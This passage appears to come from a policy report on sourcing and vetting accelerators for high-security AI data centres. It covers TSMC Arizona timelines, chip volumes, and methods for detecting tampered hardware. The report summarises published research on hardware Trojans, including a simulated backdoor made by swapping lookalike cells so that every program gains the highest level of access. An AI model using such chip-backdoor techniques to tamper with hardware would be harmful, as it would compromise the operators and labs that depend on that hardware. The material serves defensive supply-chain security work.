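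| Second factory, 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory, 2 nm and a later process | Equipment due from September 2027 | Volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 | None found |
| Fifth factory | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | None |
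| First packaging plant | Early construction | CoWoS before 2029 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates, and most of the rest comes from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The packaging target comes from a TSMC executive quoted in April by Nellis and Cherney of Reuters. Another company, Amkor, is building a packaging campus in Peoria, Arizona, that could handle some of TSMC's chips.

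TSMC's second Arizona factory will reach volume production about two years after construction ended, so a finished building is a poor guide to when chips will be available. In December 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) relayed a report that equipment would start arriving between July and September 2026, but by July Chen said it would be the fourth quarter. Once the machines are in place, qualifying the line and raising output can take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, which need more than 1,000 manufacturing steps. The target for production is still 2027, so the later start leaves less time to fix problems.

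The dates for the later plants are much less certain. Wei was asked twice in July when the latest $100 billion would produce capacity, and he said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. That is normal for a chipmaker, but it means a government can't treat the announced total as supply that will arrive by a certain year.

TSMC's growth in Arizona also won't end the dependence on Taiwan. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, the state is expected to have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below once all the announced factories are finished. Wei said that TSMC was also building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan.

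Intel is the other American source of leading-edge logic, but it still has few outside customers for its 18A process.

Companies also assemble servers in the United States. Supermicro builds them in San Jose, California, and in April 2025 NVIDIA announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build its AI systems in Houston and Fort Worth, Texas. There don't seem to be public figures for how many racks the two Texas sites now ship. The import figures suggest that American plants couldn't soon replace those in Taiwan and Mexico.

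### How many accelerators a one-gigawatt site needs

The biggest AI data centers are now around one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The number of accelerators such a site can hold depends mostly on how much power each rack draws.

Server makers list a Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs at about 130 kilowatts. If cooling, power conversion, storage and other equipment add 20 percent, each rack needs 156 kilowatts, and one gigawatt supports about 6,400 racks, or 460,000 GPUs.

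Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* provides a rough check by estimating that a data center draws about twice the combined rated power of its AI chips. At a rated 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, that gives 2.4 kilowatts each and a total of about 417,000 GPUs, which is reasonably close. Newer racks that drew 200 kilowatts each would reduce the total to 300,000, although each GPU would do more work.

By comparison with the 460,000, the five designers would sell 18 million H100-equivalents a year at the pace of the last quarter of 2025, and sales have since grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held throughout 2026, the year's total would be about 33 million. The total may have been lower, because Epoch AI sees signs, though not statistically significant ones, that growth has slowed between chip generations.

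If a modern accelerator equals 2.5 H100s, those totals imply a world output of roughly 7 to 13 million accelerators a year. Google's chips give some support for this ratio, since the roughly 800,000 that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s. Excluding Huawei's 3 percent doesn't change the range at this level of precision.

One site would need 4 to 7 percent of that output, which is a lot for a single customer. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had shipped only about 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. But a lab building such a site would buy about as many accelerators without a sourcing rule. Under the loosest definition, or an allied list that includes Taiwan, the rule would mostly require the lab to check where the other parts came from, without adding to the demand for chips.

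Five labs with one such site each would need 2.3 million accelerators, between 18 and 33 percent of a year's output. They could spread the orders over two or three years. Meeting this demand would be much harder if the law required special features that only one production line could supply, because all five labs would then be waiting for that line.

The rule that requires American logic is more restrictive, though perhaps not impossible to meet. TSMC doesn't publish the output of its first Arizona factory, so this estimate uses an invented figure of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest logic chips. If two-thirds of them work and each accelerator uses two, one wafer supplies 20 accelerators. The one-gigawatt site would then need 23,000 wafers, just over a month's output at that rate.

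The factory could process that many in five weeks if it made nothing else, but other customers need it too. GeekRadar notes that Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. If accelerators got a tenth of the wafers, the factory could supply 480,000 a year, just enough for one site. If a law required five labs to use American-made logic chips at the same time, they would have to either wait a long time or compete with Apple for capacity.

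Even with enough suitable wafers, shortages of memory and packaging could limit the supply of accelerators. The site's accelerators would need about 3.7 million stacks of HBM, at eight stacks each, and all three memory makers have effectively sold out. They would also need space on TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines, which are short of capacity even without a rule about trusted suppliers. CNAS reports that this shortage led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

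### How much a small protected site needs

The small site from the previous section had 10,000 accelerators. At 72 to a rack, they would fill 139 racks, which would draw about 22 megawatts. They make up about 0.1 percent of world output, and a supplier could probably supply them without affecting its other customers.

| Definition | Accelerators a year | One-gigawatt site (460,000) | Small site (10,000) |
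|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary supplier, judged by the main chips | 7 to 13 million | 4 to 7 percent of output | About 0.1 percent |
| Allied countries, with Taiwan | 7 to 13 million | 4 to 7 percent of output | About 0.1 percent |
| American logic, allied memory and packaging | Perhaps 480,000 | Nearly a year's output | About eight days' output |
| Allied countries, without Taiwan | Almost none | Not possible yet | Probably not possible yet |
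| Entirely American | None | Not possible yet | Not possible yet |

A small site needs so few chips that it has some options a large one doesn't. Its logic chips would take 500 wafers, less than a day's output for the imagined Arizona factory. A lab could ask for all of them to come from one production run and have its own observers follow the wafers through packaging. It could also buy 1,000 spare accelerators at the same time, so that it wouldn't have to accept replacements from an unfamiliar source later.

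The site would need 80,000 stacks of HBM, which is a small order for an existing memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of an older type to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. But the order is still out of reach under the all-American definition, because nobody has built an HBM production line in the United States and no company would build one for 80,000 stacks. The Pentagon had the same problem with small orders of advanced chips.

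A site that only runs finished models might avoid HBM, because some accelerators keep a model's weights in memory on the logic chip itself. Each chip holds very little, so a two-terabyte model could need thousands of them. The designers would also still have to find an American factory and packaging plant. This approach might suit a government determined to have one fully American facility, but it wouldn't help with training.

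The government pilot sites that Nevo proposed for IFP are fairly similar to this small site. Nevo also suggests keeping them available as emergency facilities for models found only after training to need strong protection. Under the first or second definition, the government could buy the few thousand accelerators such a site needs on today's market. It could therefore start without waiting for production in Arizona, and later replace the accelerators with American-made ones if a complete supply became available.

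### Whether the hardware could arrive by 2028 or 2029

A lab that begins in January 2027 has one to three years to meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Only some of the steps fit easily into that time.

| Step | Typical time | Result of starting in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Make and package an existing accelerator, once a lab has a place in the queue | Several months | 2027 |
| Build a large data center | Perhaps one to three years | 2028 to 2030 |
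| Design a new accelerator for an existing process | Perhaps two to three years | 2029 to 2030 |
| Build a new chip factory | Two to four years, sometimes longer | 2029 to 2031 or later |
| Develop a new process and product, build capacity and reach high volume | More than five years | 2032 or later |

The figures for factories and new processes come from CNAS and TSMC. The estimates for a data center and for a chip on an existing process are less precise because they depend heavily on how much the builder or designer can reuse. A shielded building that meets intelligence-agency rules would probably take longer than an ordinary one.

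Securing manufacturing capacity may take longer than making the chips. TSMC reportedly refused requests from both NVIDIA and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and CNAS reports that they had also reserved all of the fourth Arizona factory's output before construction started. A well-funded lab can outbid others for some parts, but long-term contracts cover much of the remaining supply, and CNAS warns that extra capacity may be unavailable at any price.

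Labs that already have large orders could ask their supplier to fill part of an existing order from a particular factory, with better records of who handled the chips, instead of asking for additional chips. TSMC would lose some flexibility but would not need extra capacity. This would give established customers an advantage over new labs, which lawmakers would have to consider if they set the same deadline for everyone.

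These dates depend heavily on how trusted supply is defined. A lab could order accelerators from non-adversary companies now, and an allied list that includes Taiwan would delay the order only if the list also excluded Mexican assembly. Modern accelerators with American logic should become available in late 2027 or 2028. Under an allied list without Taiwan, a lab would have to wait for packaging in Arizona, which might arrive just in time if TSMC meets its goal. Even then, the first year's output would be small compared with Taiwan's. There is no credible date for an entirely American accelerator, because TSMC's packaging plant doesn't solve the memory problem.

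However, the definition doesn't change how long it would take to get the security features that the draft SL5 standard requires and current accelerators lack. If a designer agreed to add them in early 2027, the chip would arrive in 2029 at the earliest on the estimate above, at the end of the Task Force's window. Thiergart and colleagues are right that conversations about these features have to start first. A lab that spent 2027 negotiating which countries its suppliers could come from, and left the features until later, could end up with trusted machines that still don't meet SL5.

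### Replacing what labs already own

AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI, although people in the industry disagree about the exact figure. The shortage may keep hardware in use longer. CNAS quotes Meta as planning to keep some older data centers in service longer because it can't get new servers quickly enough. So a machine that a lab buys at the end of 2026 will very likely still be running in 2029.

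The growth in purchases weakens the case for imposing sourcing rules immediately. If a lab's purchases of computing power rise 2.5-fold each year, in line with the market, hardware from the last two years makes up 84 percent of all the computing power it has ever bought. A lab that bought only vetted machines from the start of 2027 could therefore have 84 percent of its computing power on them by the end of 2028 without scrapping any older ones. It could move the older machines to work that never involves its most valuable weights.

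The calculation assumes that vetted hardware is as plentiful as ordinary hardware. That might be true under the first definition, or under the second if it includes Taiwan. If the lab had to rely on a tenth of one Arizona factory's output, its fleet would stop growing long before it reached that proportion.

The Task Force's six-month switch is harder to reconcile with these lead times. In six months a lab could move staff, change its software and bring already installed equipment into service. It couldn't count on getting new accelerators, and chips may take more time to get running after delivery. The trusted machines would therefore have to be installed already, doing ordinary work until the switch. Their spare parts and firmware would also have to be vetted throughout, because otherwise the lab would no longer know what was in the machines.

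## What testing can show about delivered hardware

If a lab could show that a delivered machine is free of tampering, it would matter much less who made it. Tests can show this for some parts of a server and some kinds of tampering. But nearly every test compares the device with a reference, such as a firmware fingerprint, a design file or another chip. If the reference comes from the company the lab distrusts, a match is only weak evidence that the device is safe.

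### Checking firmware against a known-good copy

The cheapest test is the firmware measurement that attestation relies on. It doesn't damage the hardware, so a lab can run it on every machine as often as it likes.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how the company checks machines in its own data centers. Before the job scheduler gives a machine any work, Google collects signed measurements from the machine's roots of trust and compares them with a policy written for that machine. A machine that doesn't match gets no jobs and no user data. If a technician loaded altered firmware during a repair, the machine would probably fail this check before it handled anything valuable.

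NIST (2022) shows buyers how to run a similar check on newly delivered laptops and servers, using information the vendor stored in each device. Ruiloba Portilla describes a further protection, in which a delivered machine won't start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know.

These checks, like attestation in general, require the lab to trust the maker, because the maker supplies the approved fingerprints. They also can't detect extra circuits, because those don't change the firmware. An altered root of trust could report the approved fingerprint while the chip runs different firmware.

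A customer is harder to deceive when different companies make the chip and run the data center, because the two would have to collude. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that this separation is disappearing as cloud companies make more of their own chips. A lab that rents such chips may depend on one company for the hardware, the reference values it is checked against, and the result of the check.

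### Electrical tests

In an ordinary acceptance test, the buyer feeds a chip inputs and checks the outputs. This finds broken chips quickly but can miss an implant that stays dormant until it receives a rare signal. If that signal is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need nearly 600 years on average to trigger the implant. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such tests offer negligible protection against tampering that preserves normal behavior.

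Other tests measure a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions while it works. Added circuits may change these slightly even if the outputs stay correct. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists the main difficulties: measurements are noisy, genuine chips differ from one another, and a suspicious reading gives only a rough idea of where the problem is. Many of these methods also need measurements from a "golden chip", one the tester already knows is clean.

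A lab could create its own reference by measuring several chips and then taking them apart to confirm they were clean. It would then not need the maker's measurements, but it would still need the design files to judge what it found inside.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) tests a way to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip, without comparing the chip to a "golden" chip known to be clean. The method looks for separate groups among a chip's electromagnetic measurements. On encryption circuits with four different Trojans, it clearly separated the clean state from the activated one. But a Trojan that stays dormant throughout the test would not produce a second group of measurements.

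Modern accelerators join several pieces of silicon in one package, which makes each piece harder to reach. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way for one piece to check its neighbor by sensing changes in electrical impedance. Using 500 measurements of each version of an encryption circuit, the researchers could distinguish a clean version from one that leaked its key through its power use. This experiment also relied on a clean reference, and the lab would have to trust the piece doing the checking.

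A detector built into the chip has a similar weakness, because the factory that adds a Trojan can also alter the detector so that it never responds (*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, 2015).

### X-rays

Ordinary X-ray equipment can show an extra component on a board, a replaced part or unusual wiring inside a package, so it is well suited to finding a device that someone added during shipping. A lab can also compare the boards in a delivery with each other, without a reference from the maker. This would reveal a few altered boards among many good ones, but not a change made to all of them.

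The circuits inside a chip are far too small for this equipment. Researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California developed an X-ray technique that can compare a chip with its design without destroying the chip, according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019). But Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that high-resolution X-ray methods still need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging doesn't need one, but its resolution is limited. Neither method is practical for checking deliveries to a data center.

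### Taking a chip apart

The most revealing test destroys the chip. Technicians remove the package, grind or etch away material, and photograph the exposed circuits with an electron microscope. Software then joins thousands of images and compares the result with the design file.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues published the best-known test of this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* in 2023. They used four real chips from manufacturing generations between 90 and 28 nanometers. One team made ten small changes to each chip, and another tried to find them without knowing what or where they were. The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which engineers build a chip's logic. On each chip, four changes added a cell and six replaced one cell with another.

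Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team edited the design files, because it couldn't alter finished chips, and a second team looked for mismatches between the files and the chips. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells, and raised about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were replacements on the 28-nanometer chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

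Dorschel and colleagues analyzed the same images again with a method that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It found all 24 replaced cells:

| Chip generation | Cells | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
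| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score is limited evidence that a real attack would be caught, because the first team placed its changes at random and an attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometer chip that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. In most pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it.

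To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, gave every program the highest level of access. They tested the design in simulation but didn't manufacture it. This backdoor would be easy to notice in use because forbidden operations would work. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need significantly more swaps.

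A chip's designer can fix the problem of lookalike cells with little effect on the chip. When the researchers excluded the nine cell types involved from the 28-nanometer design, its area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05 percent. But only the designer can make this change, and only before manufacturing.

Some changes may not show up in the images. An attacker in the factory could alter the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how a transistor behaves, without changing the visible layout. Special microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

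Both studies also assume that the design file is trustworthy. If a dishonest engineer put a backdoor into the design, the chip would still match the file.

### From a small test chip to an accelerator

Puschner and colleagues examined areas of only one or two square millimeters, and photographing each took 23 to 53 hours. On the 28-nanometer chip, 0.96 square millimeters took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph an 800-square-millimeter accelerator chip. Microscopes built for this work would be faster, but the much smaller features of a current accelerator would probably require finer images.

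Larger chips also produce more false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues' method raised 91 false alarms on the 28-nanometer chip, or about one per 16,000 cells. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce around 62,000 for people to check.

Photographing only the most sensitive part of the chip, such as the root of trust, might take days. That would be a reasonable compromise for a high-security site, but an attacker could put the implant elsewhere, such as in the circuits that handle the unencrypted weights.

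No published experiment of this kind seems to cover a chip as advanced as today's accelerators. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuitry and found a widening gap between academic research and modern manufacturing. The necessary equipment can cost millions of dollars, so in practice the work is mostly done for national security and supply-chain checks. Intelligence agencies may therefore be able to do much more than the public research suggests, but a private lab can't base its plans on abilities it doesn't know about.

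The public results are also hard to build on. Karadağ and colleagues tried all 30 sets of tools or data released with the papers and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

### What AI adds

Several groups now use AI to compare the images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes SEM2GDS, a system that turns microscope images into a chip layout that software can check against the original. Such systems need many training images, but preparing and photographing each chip takes so long that a single organization struggles to collect enough. The paper examines federated learning, in which organizations train a shared model without handing over their images, as a possible solution.

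Better software should reduce the false alarms, but it can't save much time. In the 2023 experiment, the detection software took only two to five hours per chip, so even instant analysis would have shortened the work by less than 15 percent. To speed up the process, researchers need faster microscopes and chip preparation.

AI may help more with tests that leave the device intact. Thummala and colleagues measured how much power microcontrollers, simple chips that control other equipment, used while running a standard task. They trained a model only on measurements from normal devices, so that it would flag anything unusual without needing examples of attacks. They propose this as a middle tier between quick functional tests and laboratory work that takes days or weeks per device. Flagged chips would go to the laboratory, and the rest could go into service.

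A GPU is far more complicated than a microcontroller, so the method might suit the small chips on a server board better. The model also has to learn from devices that really are normal. If every microcontroller from the factory contained the same implant, the model would learn to treat the implant as normal.

### How many units a lab would have to test

Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to test a sample of their accelerators but don't say how many to test. The right sample size depends mostly on how many units an attacker has altered.

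Suppose a fleet has N units, k of them are altered, and the lab tests n units chosen at random with a test that always detects an alteration. Each altered unit has an n/N chance of being sampled and a 1 − n/N chance of being missed. The chance that all k are missed is about (1 − n/N)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − n/N)^k. The formula is approximate because it treats the units as independent, but it is very close for a large fleet.

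For a fleet of 100,000, the formula gives these results:

| Altered units | Chance of catching at least one with 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 95,000 |
| 10 | 3 percent | About 25,900 |
| 100 | 26 percent | About 2,950 |
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 95 percent | About 300 |

Sampling works well against an attack that alters a large share of a factory's output, but badly against one that alters ten units on their way to one customer. The lab also has to choose the sample itself after delivery, because a dishonest supplier could send clean units for testing.

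If the test is imperfect and detects an altered unit with probability d, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^k. With ten altered units and a test that detects half of the altered units it examines, the lab would need to test about 51,800 units to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If the test detects only a quarter, even testing the entire fleet gives only a 94 percent chance.

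These figures assume that the test misses units at random. An attacker would probably put the same implant in every altered unit. If that implant consists of two lookalike cells, the test misses it every time, so testing a larger sample doesn't help.

If a test also wrongly flags 1 percent of clean units, a lab that tests 25,900 units would have to investigate about 259 clean ones. The sample would contain two or three altered units on average, so the lab would investigate roughly 100 clean units for each altered one.

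Destructive methods can't cover a fleet because the lab destroys each unit it tests. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 25,900 accelerators would cost about $780 million. Examining even the sample of 300 would take one microscope roughly 1,000 years at the speed of the 2023 experiment. If the lab found an implant, it would know that its fleet was compromised, but not which of the remaining units were affected.

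Imaging makes more sense when the attacker has changed the pattern that the factory prints on every chip. One chip is then as good a sample as 1,000, provided the images can show the change. The cheap tests suit an attack on a few machines, because a lab can run them on every unit.

### What the cloud companies told NIST

Large cloud companies have the most experience with checking hardware in bulk. At a January 2026 NIST workshop on tracing chips through the supply chain, Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft spoke about taking in secure chips. According to the summary in NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), they said that customers rely on cloud providers' hardware for secrecy and integrity, so providers must verify that it is authentic, but they "can't do it alone".

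If two of the world's largest hardware buyers need help, a frontier lab is unlikely to manage alone. "Authentic" is a weaker standard than "clean", since a chip that already had a backdoor when it left its stated maker would still count as authentic.

IBM's Effendi Leobandung presented a way to detect tampering during manufacturing without destroying the chip, using data that the factory collects during production. An earlier patent, *Secure semiconductor wafer inspection utilizing film thickness* (Leobandung, 2022), describes checking a silicon wafer by measuring the thickness of its layers and comparing the results with previous measurements. This could reveal that someone had altered or swapped the wafer between two production steps. Unlike destructive imaging, it could cover every wafer, but a lab would have to trust whoever took and stored the first measurements.

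Most of the workshop was about keeping better records. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants thought the problem too large for any one company. Companies were willing to agree on standards and shared terms, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, and they were reluctant to share proprietary data. Participants did not agree on who should pay. Packages that combine silicon from several vendors make this harder because a buyer has to verify every contributor.

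The session for cloud and chip companies set a goal of agreeing within six months on the minimum information that should accompany a chip. Participants would then test the idea in a trial and estimate its cost. In May, Lightman and colleagues said NIST would start work on a prototype in the next couple of months and probably hold another workshop in spring 2027. Even if the work stays on schedule, buyers will still need other evidence of what is inside a chip, because this work will only improve the evidence of where the chip has been.

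A companion workshop the day before dealt more directly with testing. Its report, NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), lists verification that works at scale, including AI-assisted analysis, among five priorities. Participants also wanted economic incentives for suppliers, such as purchasing requirements. A lab could create such an incentive through its own contracts, for example by making access to design files a condition of a large order.

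### Where the buyer still depends on the maker

How much a lab can learn from testing depends on where in the supply chain the tampering happened:

| Tampering | Most useful test | What the lab still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit or swapped chip | Attestation of every unit | The maker's handling of its secret keys |
| Device added to a board in transit | X-ray or visual inspection of every board | The maker's drawings, or most of the other boards |
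| Altered firmware loaded during assembly or repair | Firmware measurement on every unit | The root of trust and the maker's reference values |
| Malicious firmware in an official release | Independent review of the code | The maker's cooperation and the reviewers' skill |
| Circuit changed in the factory on every chip | Destructive imaging of a few chips | The designer's files |
| Circuit changed in the factory on a few chips | Power or electromagnetic tests, which are unproven on GPUs | The factory's own controls |
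| Backdoor in the original design | No comparison with the designer's files can reveal it | The designer |

Testing is best at detecting changes made by people who handle a finished product. A lab that tests every machine thoroughly can worry less about where a company assembles its servers or which carrier delivers them, but it should care almost as much as before about who designed the accelerator. The need to trust the chip factory falls in between, because imaging can catch some changes made there, but only with the design files and a much better process than researchers have published.

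The chip designer is usually in the best position to check the factory's work. It has the design files, it can avoid using lookalike cells, and one careful examination of a few chips would benefit all its customers. AI labs could share the cost and ask for an independent laboratory to do the examination, so that the designer wouldn't have to give its files to every buyer. A lab that designs its own accelerator could arrange the examination itself.

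To find a backdoor in the design, the lab would need something like the source code audit in RAND's SL4. If the chip company refuses, the lab has to decide whether to trust it.
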